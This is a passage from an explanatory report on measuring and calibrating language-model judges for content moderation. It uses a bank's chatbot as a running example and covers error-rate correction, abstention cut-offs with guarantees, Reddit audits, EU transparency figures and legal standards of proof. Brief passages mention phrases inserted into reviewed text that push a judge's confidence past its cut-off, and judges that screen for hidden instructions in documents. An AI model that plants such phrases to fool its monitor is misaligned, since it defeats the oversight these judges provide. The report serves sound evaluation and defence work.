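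Grouping cases by the judge's confidence can make estimates of the violation rate more accurate. To estimate how often a chatbot gave unsafe replies, Shen and colleagues limited the judge's error rates to a plausible range and estimated those rates separately for each confidence group. With few labels, this reduced the mean squared error by more than 30% compared with the best existing method they tested.

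### Reusing labels for another assistant

PPI and PPI++ need labelled outputs from the assistant that the bank is measuring. Rogan-Gladen can reuse old labels, which is why *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* prefers it. When the researchers changed the share of correct answers in the labelled set but kept the judge's error rates fixed, only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when those error rates differ between generators. He compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, where Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judges distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better for Qwen than for Gemma. With one judge, Rogan-Gladen with shared error rates estimated that Gemma was 33 points less accurate than Qwen, with an interval from 19 to 49 points. PPI++ with separate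 labels for each model correctly estimated that Gemma was more accurate, but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

The bank could make the same kind of mistake with a much smaller difference in the judge's error rates. Suppose a new assistant breaks the rule as often as the old one, but its style raises the judge's false alarm rate from 1% to 1.1%. If the bank applies the old error rates, the new assistant will appear to break the rule twice as often. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each generator before using the same rates for all of them, but that check isn't always enough. On mathematics questions, the judges' error rates looked similar for the two models, which were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still showed a clear difference between them.

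### When the labels are wrong

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* states this assumption, and Choi and colleagues list errors in human labels as a limitation of their study. When violations are rare, even very accurate human labelers can distort the result. If one reply in 1,000 is a real violation and labelers wrongly call one compliant reply in 1,000 a violation, a random sample will contain about as many false violations as real ones, and the estimated rate will roughly double.

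Dobi and colleagues' data suggest such errors are realistic. They compared single reviews by trained staff with the majority of three reviews, using expert labels as the reference. In one policy area, the majority's false alarm rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than that of single reviews, so single reviewers must have wrongly flagged at least 1.9% of the compliant items. The test items may have been harder than everyday content, but even a tenth of that rate would produce more false violations than there are real ones in the bank.

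Unclear rules can have a larger effect. Suppose that 0.1% of replies are clear violations and another 0.5% resemble the index fund sentence, which three in five officers would call a violation. With one officer per reply, the measured violation rate is 0.1% + 0.6 × 0.5% = 0.4%. The rate would be 0.1% if the bank ruled that such sentences were allowed and 0.6% if it banned them. The bank should make that ruling before it pays for thousands of labels.

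## Tests of abstention rules that promise a maximum error rate

Instead of weighing the costs of its mistakes, the bank can decide that at most 10% of the verdicts the judge gives on its own may be wrong, and that every other case goes to an officer. It then needs to know how confident the judge must be before it decides a case. With α for the limit, c for the judge's confidence and λ for the cut-off, the bank wants

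$$P(\text{verdict is wrong} \mid c \ge \lambda) \le \alpha$$

The bank has to find λ from a limited number of labelled replies, and an unlucky sample can make a bad cut-off look safe. The guarantee therefore includes a second probability, δ, the highest acceptable chance of this happening. Suppose α and δ are both 0.1, and a hundred banks each label their own sample and use the same procedure. About ninety or more of them will get a cut-off that keeps the error rate at or below 10%, but no bank can tell whether its own cut-off does.

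### From labelled replies to a cut-off

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, apply this kind of guarantee to language-model judges. The bank sets aside some labelled replies, called the calibration set, and runs the judge on them. For each cut-off, it counts the n replies that the judge would decide and the k verdicts among them that are wrong. It then calculates an upper bound on the true error rate, which is the highest rate R at which k or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least δ:

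$$\hat{R}^{+} = \sup\{R : P(\text{Binomial}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

If the judge makes no errors on n decided replies, the bound is below α once (1 − α)ⁿ is below δ. With 90% assurance (δ = 0.1), the bank needs 22 decided replies without an error to promise an error rate of at most 10%, and 230 to promise at most 1%. For the 10% limit, the bank needs 38 decided replies if the judge makes one error and 52 if it makes two.

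The bank tests cut-offs in an order it fixed in advance, starting with the strictest, and stops at the first one whose bound exceeds the limit. It then uses the last cut-off that passed. Suppose the bank has 500 labelled replies and, for now, suppose that violations are common.

| Confidence cut-off | Replies decided | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
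| 0.99 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 6.3% | pass |
| 0.95 | 150 | 6 | 4.0% | 6.9% | pass |
| 0.90 | 260 | 18 | 6.9% | 9.4% | pass |
| 0.80 | 380 | 34 | 8.9% | 11.1% | fail |

The bank would set the threshold at 0.90, and the judge would decide 52% of replies. At 0.80, the observed error rate is still below 10%, but not far enough below to rule out a true rate above 10%.

A bank that runs many tests normally has to make each one stricter, because every test is another chance to be misled. If it tried 20 cut-offs in any order and picked its favourite, it would have to divide δ by 20, which would raise the minimum number of error-free replies from 22 to 51. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this by testing the cut-offs in a fixed order. The bank can end up with an unsafe cut-off only if the earliest unsafe one on its list passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

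The first cut-off needs enough replies, though. If the judge decides only ten replies at 0.999 and gets them all right, the upper bound on its error rate is 21%, so the procedure stops there and every case goes to an officer. The bank should count the replies the judge would decide at each cut-off, without looking at their labels, before choosing the first one.

### Simulated annotators and a cascade of judges

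Jung and colleagues tested the procedure with models from 2023 and early 2024 on preference judgments, in which a judge picks the better of two texts. They also proposed a confidence signal called simulated annotators. The judge is given five examples of one person's past choices and predicts what that person would choose in the new case. It repeats this for five people and averages the probability of each answer across them. Its confidence is the higher average.

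On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, this reduced GPT-4's ECE from 0.217 with token probabilities to 0.095. Most of the gain came from running the judge with varied examples, since the ECE was still only 0.113 when the researchers replaced the annotators' choices with coin flips. The real choices mattered more on TL;DR, a set of summaries, where the ECE was 0.196 with token probabilities, 0.079 with coin flips and 0.039 with the real choices.

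The researchers then arranged three judges in a cascade. Mistral-7B, the cheapest, decided the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to GPT-3.5, which passed its own uncertain cases to GPT-4. Each judge had its own cut-off, fitted on the cases that the earlier judges had passed on. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it can't exceed the highest of the three. The judges share the allowed 10% chance of being misled, so each needs at least 33 error-free cases instead of 22.

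The test on TL;DR had a target of 90% agreement with people and was repeated on 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 500 calibration cases.

| Method | Cases decided | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 decides if its confidence is at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4 with the lowest cut-off whose observed error was below 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
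| Cascade with upper bounds | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third method met the target in fewer than half of the runs because it did not account for chance variation in the calibration set. *CorrectGuard* reports that about 36% of Qwen3Guard's decisions could go unreviewed at an error rate of 10%. The same caution applies here because that error rate was measured, with no guaranteed upper bound.

A judge that is wrong more often than the target error rate α has to abstain on some cases. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives the minimum share as (μ − α)/(1 − α), where μ is the share of all cases the judge gets wrong. This minimum assumes that the judge abstains only on its own mistakes. GPT-4 agreed with people on 79% of the summary pairs, so with perfect confidence scores it would have had to abstain on about 12% of them. The cascade abstained on 44%, which shows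 how much imperfect scores can reduce coverage.

The cascade tended to abstain on cases that people also found hard to agree on. In chatbot conversations with three to five annotators each, an average of 82% of annotators backed the majority on cases it abstained on, compared with 90% on those it decided. The bank's officers would therefore receive many replies like the index fund sentence.

### Looking up evidence before abstaining

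When a judge is unsure because it lacks facts, it can look for them before abstaining. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, tested this with judges that decided whether answers to factual questions were correct. If the uncertainty in the judge's token probabilities exceeded a cut-off, the system ran a web search, added the top three results to the prompt and asked again. If the uncertainty of the second verdict exceeded a separate cut-off, the judge abstained.

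The table shows how many cases an eight-billion-parameter Qwen judge decided, with an error limit of 20% and 95% assurance.

| Question set | Without lookup | With lookup | With lookup, strictly valid version |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 5% |

The last two columns differ because the researchers searched up to a million pairs of cut-offs and chose the pair that let the judge decide the most cases. The upper bound holds for a pair fixed in advance, but not for one chosen by such a search. Their strictly valid version divides δ by the number of pairs, and on NQ-Open the judge then decides no more cases than it did without lookup. This correction is stricter than necessary because the judge decides almost the same cases with neighbouring pairs, so a valid method could achieve coverage somewhere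 between the two columns. The bank could avoid most of the problem by using separate labelled cases to choose a short list of pairs and the order in which to test them.

The error guarantee applies to each run, not just to the average across runs. Badshah and colleagues point out that average error rates stayed below the limit even without the correction, but with an average error of 18% and a spread of one to two points between runs, some runs probably exceeded the 20% limit.

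Much of the increase from 5% to 74% in HotpotQA cases decided may come from the new prompt and the second cut-off rather than the lookup. The paper says that versions without retrieval decided at most 7% of these cases, but its table gives 57% for a version that used the second prompt with the space for search results left empty. Asking the judge to check its first verdict, also without new evidence, did give only 7%.

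For the bank, the equivalent of a web search would be fetching the customer's earlier messages. That wouldn't help with replies that are unclear only because of the rule.

### Training a confidence score

The number of cases a judge can decide depends on how well its confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to separate them. The network takes in the judge's probabilities after different sets of example annotations. They trained it to score cases where the judge agreed with people above cases where it didn't, by a margin that adapts to the data. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUROC for telling agreement from disagreement on AlpacaEval rose from 0.616 with simulated annotators to 0.705. But the method needs about 3,000 extra training examples for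 each dataset, and the judge must run many prompts for every new case, 155 if there are five annotators with five examples each.

A cascade of three open models used the score, with a target of 85% agreement and a promised success rate of 90%.

| Dataset | Runs that met the target, simulated annotators | Runs that met the target, trained score | Cases decided, trained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 94.8% | 38.4% |
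| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| TL;DR | 73.6% | 79.2% | 47.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 46.9% | 51.6% | 36.9% |

The trained score helped on all four datasets, but two remained well short of the promised 90%. Jin and colleagues blame such failures on confidence that doesn't rise steadily with human agreement, which they say the guarantee requires. That explanation is hard to accept, because fixed-sequence testing stays valid even when the confidence scores are badly ordered. An unsafe cut-off still has at most a δ chance of passing, so bad ordering should only make the procedure stop early and decide fewer cases. Yet with token probabilities as the confidence signal, the cascade decided 58.6% of the HH-RLHF cases and missed the target in all 1,000 runs. Some other part of the experiment must have violated the conditions of the proof. The bank can test its own set-up the same way, by splitting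 its labelled replies many times and counting how often the guarantee holds.

Coverage depends on how well the judge's confidence ranks its answers, and this ranking gets worse when the judge has many options. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had judges pick the best of several texts. With a large Qwen judge on TL;DR, the stricter of two cut-offs had lower agreement in 14% of comparisons when there were five texts and in 34% when there were twenty (a random order would give about 50%). Their remedy is to have the judge first draw up a short list that very probably contains the right answer, then choose from that list or abstain. A bank that asks which of twenty rules a reply breaks might have the same problem, and could avoid it by asking about one rule at a time.

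### An average over all decided cases

The limit applies to the overall error rate across decided cases. In the bank's table above, lowering the cut-off from 0.95 to 0.90 added 110 replies, of which 12 (11%) were errors. The procedure accepted them because the more confident verdicts kept the overall error rate within the limit. A bank that cares about each reply should compare each reply's violation probability with the review band.

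Averaging errors over all replies is most misleading when violations are rare. If one reply in 1,000 is a violation, a judge that calls every reply compliant is right 99.9% of the time. It can pass a test for an error limit of 1% without ever abstaining, even though it catches no violations. That test requires 230 replies judged without error, and a sample of that size would contain no violations 79% of the time. The judge from the previous section that caught 95% of violations is wrong on 1.0% of all replies, so it would have to abstain on some of them to meet a limit of 0.5%. The judge that calls everything compliant could meet that limit while deciding every case.

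An acceptable average error rate can also hide a high error rate in one group, such as replies about pensions. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate what it would take to promise a maximum error rate for each group separately. They assume an error limit of 10%, 95% assurance across all groups, and an 80% chance that any given group passes.

| Groups | True error rate | Decided cases needed in each group |
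|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

Adding groups raises the number of decided cases needed per group fairly little, although fifty groups at 5% still need 22,500 in total. The distance between the true error rate and the limit affects the number needed far more. These figures are a better guide for planning than the 22 replies mentioned earlier, since few judges complete a calibration set without a mistake.

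### Cases unlike the calibration set

The proof assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues mildly departed from this by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The cascade met an 85% target in 91.0% of runs, though it decided 55% of cases instead of 63%. This is reassuring for a bank that replaces its assistant with a similar one.

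Kotte tested a larger change by taking cut-offs set on one dataset and using them on another. The cut-offs came from a related method, conformal risk control, applied to models that extracted information or answered questions. The error rate exceeded the promised limit in 14 of 16 transfers. Methods that kept adjusting the cut-off as cases arrived failed just as often.

The text under review can also push the judge's confidence past the cut-off, as the inserted phrases did in Principle-Bench's failed cascade. If a bank calibrates on ordinary replies, the promised maximum error rate does not apply to replies that contain such phrases.

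### Agreement with labels

An "error" in these tests is a verdict that differs from the label. Where a case had several annotators, Jung and colleagues used the majority's choice as the label, so a 3 to 2 split counted the same as a unanimous vote. If three of five officers call the index fund sentence a violation, a judge that clears it makes an error, and this counts toward the error rate as much as missing "put your savings in fund X today".

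When each reply has only one officer's label, disagreement among officers limits how often the judge can match the labels. Suppose a fifth of replies resemble the index fund sentence and officers agree on the rest. Even a judge that always gives the majority's answer would match a single officer's label in only 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92% of cases. To reach a 95% target, it would have to send some of the contested replies to people.

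The choice of labels can determine whether the judge is usable. In Badshah and colleagues' main results, another language model produced the "true" labels by comparing each answer with a reference. With those labels and an error limit of 15%, a larger Qwen judge decided 56% of the NQ-Open cases. It decided none when the labels instead required an exact match with the reference wording. The judge and the answers were the same, but exact matching counted many correct answers as wrong.

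### Separate limits for misses and false alarms

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, set a limit on the share of violations a judge may miss. Their judges screen for attacks, such as hidden instructions in a document, and for leaks of confidential information. The researchers calculated the upper bound on the miss rate from violations alone, so a judge that calls everything compliant can't meet the limit. Because many judges return only a yes or no, with no confidence cut-off to adjust, they chose among system prompts. Of the prompts that met the limit, they picked the one that let through the most harmless content.

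Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on new test cases, but the amount of harmless content blocked depended on the search method. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge and a 10% limit on missed attacks, repeatedly rewriting prompts produced one that let through only 58% of harmless inputs in one dataset. Choosing from 20 ready-made prompts raised this to 84% under the same limit. However, this simpler method produced no certified prompt in 4 of 12 settings, including both datasets when the judge was GPT-5.4-mini and the limit was 10%.

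Jawad and colleagues leave open how their method could control both misses and false alarms. A bank whose judge gives a violation probability can control both with two fixed-sequence tests, each using half of δ. The first uses labelled violations to find the highest cut-off below which the judge can clear replies on its own while clearing at most 10% of violations. The second uses labelled compliant replies to find the lowest cut-off above which the judge can flag replies on its own while flagging at most 1% of compliant ones. Officers read everything in between. Both error rates have a fixed denominator, so relaxing a cut-off can't lower them, though it could lower the error rate among decided cases.

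For 90% assurance overall, the bank needs at least 299 compliant replies, none of them flagged, and 29 violations, none of them cleared. Compliant replies are easy to find, but if one reply in 1,000 is a violation, finding 29 violations takes about 29,000 randomly chosen replies. If the judge really clears 5% of violations, the bank would need 179 violations for an 80% chance of passing, based on the figure from Priye and colleagues, and would have to label about 179,000 replies to find them.

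It could instead collect violations from customer complaints or have its officers write some, but the promised maximum error rate would then hold only for violations like those. Replies the judge already flagged are the worst source, because they leave out the violations the judge misses.

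## Records of real moderation decisions and human review

Social media platforms apply written rules to far more content than any benchmark contains. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) counted 630 million moderation decisions that eight platforms filed in a public EU database in the second half of 2025. Such records cover ordinary content under rules in force, but they include only what a company checked and wrote down.

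### Reddit decisions checked against the rules

O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, studied more than 193,000 decisions that a language model made about Reddit content. The model ran offline, so none of its decisions affected a real post. The researchers, who work at Reddit, compared the model's decisions with those of human moderators. They then gave each of the model's decisions to an auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, along with the content, Reddit's general rules, and the community's own rules and precedents.

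The auditor judged whether the decision to remove or approve followed from the rules. It labeled a decision robustly defensible if a rule directly supported it, plausibly defensible if ambiguous rules could reasonably support it, and indefensible otherwise. It also assessed whether the same rules could justify the opposite decision, and the researchers used this assessment to measure ambiguity.

| Measure | Random sample (26,902 decisions) | Sample with more contested cases (19,899) |
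|---|---|---|
| F1 against moderators' decisions | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensible decisions | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguous decisions | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Missed removals that were defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |

O'Herlihy and Català conclude that agreement with moderators badly understates how well the model follows the rules. Part of the 33-point gap they report comes from comparing F1 with the defensible share, which is a different kind of score. F1 ignores content that both the model and the moderators approve, while the defensible share includes it. The bank's judge that is right about 99% of replies has an F1 of only 16%, because violations are so rare. In the contested sample, the model and the moderators disagreed on 6,760 decisions, so they agreed on 66%, which is 21 points below the defensible share of 87.3%.

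The finding about missed removals doesn't depend on F1. When the model approved content that a moderator had removed, the auditor could defend about four in five of the approvals. But approvals are easy to defend, because the auditor only needs to find that no rule clearly forbids the content. The moderator may have relied on a local norm that nobody had written down. A defensible verdict may also differ from the one the operator wants, since some cases, like the index fund sentence, can be defended either way.

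The auditor may also share the model's mistakes, since an appendix describes the same Gemini model as both decision maker and auditor for the contested sample. An auditor biased towards the model would find many of its decisions defensible, as this one did. The researchers wrongly argue that it would have found few.

As an outside check, 121 people rated 30 cases, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the auditor's. With so few cases, the true correlation could be between about 0.4 and 0.8. Even a high correlation would show only that people and the auditor ranked the cases similarly, not that people would defend 80% of the missed removals.

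### Three signals from the auditor

The model's confidence in its final answer was useless as a warning. It stayed between 0.95 and 0.99 whether or not the moderators agreed. O'Herlihy and Català instead took token probabilities from three places in the auditor's output:

- the probability of the defensibility level it chose, p
- the entropy, or spread, of its probabilities for calling the relevant precedents high, medium or low in weight, H
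- the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether the rules could justify the opposite decision, q

They combined the three into one score, with weights fitted to the auditor's own defensibility levels:

$$S = \exp(0.63 \ln p - 0.01H - 0.36q)$$

The entropy hardly counts. The researchers explain that it mainly separates robustly from plausibly defensible decisions, and the fit treats those as the same.

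S is presented as the probability that a decision is defensible, but it can't be that for indefensible decisions, because the formula uses the probability of whichever level the auditor chose. If the auditor is certain that a decision is indefensible, p is 1, and S is still at least e<sup>−0.36</sup>, or 0.70. Indefensible decisions averaged about 0.71, and defensible ones averaged 0.90 or slightly more. The expected calibration error on the random sample was still only 0.042 to 0.057, because 92% of the decisions were defensible and most scores were close to 0.9. A bank would do better to use the auditor's probability of "indefensible" directly.

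Repeated runs were more informative. The researchers audited 100 contested decisions 1,000 times each, and for 44 of them the auditor answered "indefensible" in 10% to 90% of runs. Making the auditor's word choices more random barely changed which cases were unstable. The researchers take this as evidence that ambiguous rules cause the instability, although cases that are hard for the model to read could produce the same pattern.

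### Fuller rules, fewer ambiguous decisions

The strongest part of the study is a test on 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit, a large community whose moderators have refined their rules for more than a decade. The auditor judged each decision three times, using a different version of the rules each time.

| Rule text | Ambiguous decisions | Ambiguous removals | Indefensible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
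| Titles only | 18.2% | 32.0% | 962 |
| Titles with short descriptions | 8.8% | 10.2% | 757 |
| Full text with examples and exceptions | 7.4% | 10.2% | 722 |

Only the rule text changed, so the wording must have caused the drop. Most of the drop came from adding short descriptions. Removals benefited most, because a removal needs a rule that supports it, and a rule's title alone often doesn't make clear whether the rule supports the removal.

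The ambiguity measure wrongly counts decisions that the auditor judges plainly wrong, because the auditor naturally reports that the rules support the opposite decision. Such cases probably made up about a third of the total on the random sample. This flaw can't explain this result, though, because indefensible decisions on r/AskReddit fell by only 240, while ambiguous ones fell by about 4,000.

In the test, fuller rules made a model less likely to identify two possible answers, but this doesn't show that moderators would agree more often. The bank's rule, "must not recommend a specific investment", is about as informative as a Reddit rule title, so adding a sentence on whether naming a fund as an example counts as a recommendation could help a great deal. The bank can test a draft on old replies in the same way, but it should also have officers judge some of those replies under both the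 current rule and the draft.

O'Herlihy and Català don't want every rule to be as specific as possible, because detailed rules can create loopholes. A bank rule against naming a fund, for example, would miss a reply that describes a fund in enough detail to identify it. They also point out that Reddit keeps its rules general so that moderators can deal with new situations.

### Automating only where the rules are clear

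The researchers propose a gate that would allow automation only in communities where at least 90% of the model's decisions are defensible and at most 15% are ambiguous, based on at least 25 decisions. Moderators would decide everything in other communities. In a test on past data, the gate covered 78.6% of decisions. Reddit had not deployed it when the study appeared.

The study reports that the gate reduces risk by 64.9%, but its own figures don't support this. The share of automated decisions that are indefensible falls from 5.66% to 2.72%, a reduction of 52%. The reduction is 62% if we also count the indefensible decisions that the model no longer makes because people decide those cases.

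Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers used the same decisions to choose the communities and to measure the improvement. Small communities can also pass by luck. If 15% of the model's decisions in a community are indefensible, a sample of 25 will contain two or fewer indefensible ones about a quarter of the time, which meets the 90% requirement.

The gate also passes or fails each community as a whole, so the model would still decide the contested cases in a community that passes. A bank could use a similar gate to choose which of its rules to automate. The bank would then need the judge's violation probability, or past disagreement among officers, to identify hard cases under those rules.

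### Error rates in public reports

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires companies to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The reporting template now includes accuracy, precision and recall. Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures from the first reports in this format, which cover the second half of 2025.

If a platform's three figures describe the same set of cases, they also reveal what share of those cases were violations. With A for accuracy, P for precision and R for recall, that share is

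$$\pi = \frac{1 - A}{1 + R/P - 2R}$$

The last column below applies this formula to the reported figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| YouTube | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 75% |
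| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |

The platforms evidently measured different things. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 1 even though it misses almost half of violations, which can happen when nearly all content is harmless. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same cases, because a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.95 would mean an accuracy of at least 0.89. YouTube's recall was 0.0015 for user content and 0.9996 for ads.

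TikTok seems to have defined recall differently, as the share of known violations that software handled. By that definition, a violating video that nobody finds isn't a miss. TikTok's reported recall is 93.8%, and according to Social Media Today, the company said its systems acted on the same percentage of violating content without human review. A difference in definitions may also explain why TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, while the new template shows 91.8% for the second.

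Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that the law doesn't define accuracy. A platform can check a random sample of decisions, or count every decision that no user successfully appeals as correct. The second method costs almost nothing, and a platform can improve its score by granting fewer appeals. The template requires companies to describe their method, but not to provide any information about calibration.

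### What appeals can prove

The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through the platforms' internal systems under the Act. The 30% is not the error rate for all moderation decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they will win.

Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, show that appeals can still set a minimum for the number of wrong removals. If a platform makes D removals and reverses R of them, and at most a share ε of those reversals were themselves mistaken or made for other reasons, then

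$$\text{share of removals that were wrong} \ge \frac{(1 - \varepsilon)R}{D}$$

In the paper's example, a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, then reverses 47,000 out of a million. It has broken its promise unless more than 36% of those reversals weren't real admissions of error. This reasoning holds however few people appeal, but only if the second reviewer had the same evidence and the same rule as the first. The paper is purely theoretical, and the Act doesn't require platforms to set such a target in advance.

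The minimum can be far below the true share of wrong flags. The bank's judge flags 1,094 of 100,000 replies, and 999 of those flags are wrong. If customers contest 50 of the blocked replies and the bank releases all 50, its records show only that at least 4.6% of the flags were wrong, when the real figure is 91%.

User reports also give a minimum count of misses. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) describes disputes over suspected scams that platforms had left online. An outside appeals body found violations in 86% of them. Those cases are real misses by the body's reading of the rules, but people had already flagged them as suspicious, so the 86% is weak evidence about other content. The bank would learn even less from complaints, because a customer who receives a forbidden recommendation may be pleased with it and not complain.

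### Which cases reach a person

It is hard to find a detailed public account of a company that sends its judge model's uncertain verdicts to staff. In its test of VERDI, described earlier, Indeed calculated how many errors such a system would have caught, but didn't follow one in operation. Agarwal and colleagues write that automated systems now decide essentially every eligible case unless the law requires human review, and that people mostly check samples to measure quality.

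TikTok's figures are consistent with this. Social Media Today reported that software made 94.1% of the platform's roughly 104 million removals in the first half of 2026 without human review. The figure doesn't show whether the other 5.9% went to human reviewers because the software was unsure or for another reason, such as a user's report.

Public records often don't establish whether a person took part in a moderation decision. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their entries in the EU database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its entries as involving no automation, although it had supposedly acted on the content the day it was posted.

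Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on user complaints, and forbids platforms to make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) that this doesn't oblige a person to read every complaint. They note that the Act's introductory text calls for human review of complaint systems, not of individual complaints. They propose that experts study representative samples of decisions, with individual review reserved for serious cases such as the loss of an account.

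Their reading fits poorly with Article 20's reference to "decisions", because a complaint that software settles alone is hard to describe as decided by more than automated means, even if staff later check a sample. But checking a sample would give a company better evidence about its error rate than reading only the cases that users contest.

### Reviewers who see the verdict first

Human review helps only if the reviewer actually checks the case. Griffin and Stallman cite research on automation bias, the tendency to trust and defer to decision-making software. They expect overworked moderators with strict quotas to approve automated decisions without much thought. They report no experiment of their own, so their article doesn't measure how often moderators defer to a language model's verdict.

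Agarwal and colleagues cite related evidence about decisions drafted by people. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals sent a random 5% to 10% of its draft opinions to quality reviewers, but the reviews had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent cases back. The reviewers may have deferred to the drafts, or they may have applied different standards from the court.

A simple calculation shows how much deference could matter to the bank. Between 0.056 and 0.5, where the bank sends replies to officers, the judge's more likely answer is "compliant". Suppose officers see that answer first and accept it without checking in a share d of cases, but are always right when they do check. At a violation probability of p, a review then has an expected cost of 0.5 + 9dp. It is the cheapest option only when

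$$\frac{0.5}{9(1-d)} < p < \frac{0.5}{1 + 9d}$$

| Verdicts accepted without checking | Review band |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.056 to 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.069 to 0.18 |
| 40% | 0.093 to 0.109 |
| over 44% | none |

If officers wave through almost half of the replies, the bank would save money by flagging or releasing every reply automatically.

The records are also unreliable if officers tend to defer to the judge. Their answers will make the judge look accurate, and a recalibration map fitted to those answers will preserve its mistakes. The bank can avoid this by having officers record their own answer before they see the verdict, at least on the sample it uses for measurement. It can also add a few known violations marked "compliant" to the ordinary queue and count how many the officers catch.

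### Cases nobody reviewed

The largest gap in field records is the lack of labels for content that nobody reviewed. If the bank's officers read only the flagged replies, they will find 95 violations and none of the five that the judge missed. Recall calculated only from known violations, as TikTok's appears to be, would then be 100%.

Collecting flags for longer won't help, because it adds no information about unflagged replies. Only the random sample of unflagged replies described earlier can provide that information. Reddit's researchers could study missed removals only because moderators had independently decided the same cases.

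Records often leave out other information that later studies need. The bank must store the judge's probability along with its verdict so that researchers can check calibration. It should also keep the version of the rule that applied, the messages the judge and the officer each saw, and each officer's answer before any discussion. Without these, researchers can't tell why an appeal succeeded.

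## What legal standards of proof can and cannot supply

Courts also have to decide whether someone broke a rule when they can't be certain. Common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, set a standard of proof in advance. In an ordinary civil claim, the claimant must show that the alleged facts are more likely true than not, which US courts call a preponderance of the evidence. US courts require "clear and convincing evidence" for some more serious decisions, such as ending a parent's rights over a child. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The bank might hope to use one of these standards instead of estimating what its own mistakes cost.

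### Standards of proof as cut-offs

The legal scholar John Kaplan treated the standards as cut-offs in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968). Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give his rule, which is to convict when the probability of guilt, p, satisfies

$$p > \frac{1}{1 + D_g/D_i}$$

Here D<sub>g</sub> is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and D<sub>i</sub> is the harm of convicting an innocent one. The formula is the same as the bank's cost-based cut-off, with a conviction in place of a flag. If both errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5, which matches the civil standard. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the cut-off is 10/11, or about 0.91.

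The bank has the opposite priority, since it counts a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. If it blocked replies only when the probability of a violation was above 0.91, it would let through the index fund sentence, which has a probability of 0.7, even though flagging it would do far less expected harm. The bank can use Kaplan's method, but the criminal standard reflects the harm of imprisoning innocent people and doesn't suit decisions about blocking chat messages.

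Blackstone may also have meant a ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) shows that a cut-off of 0.91 can lead to any such ratio. Suppose 900 defendants each have a 0.95 probability of guilt and another 100 each have a probability of 0.5. The court convicts the 900, including about 45 innocent people, and acquits the 100, including about 50 guilty ones, so the two kinds of error are almost equal in number. If the second group's probability were 0.2, only about 20 guilty people would be acquitted, fewer than the 45 wrongly convicted.

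### Numbers from judges and jurors

Courts rarely put numbers on standards of proof. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) note that appeal courts discourage defining reasonable doubt even in words. Researchers have therefore asked judges and jurors what probability they would require.

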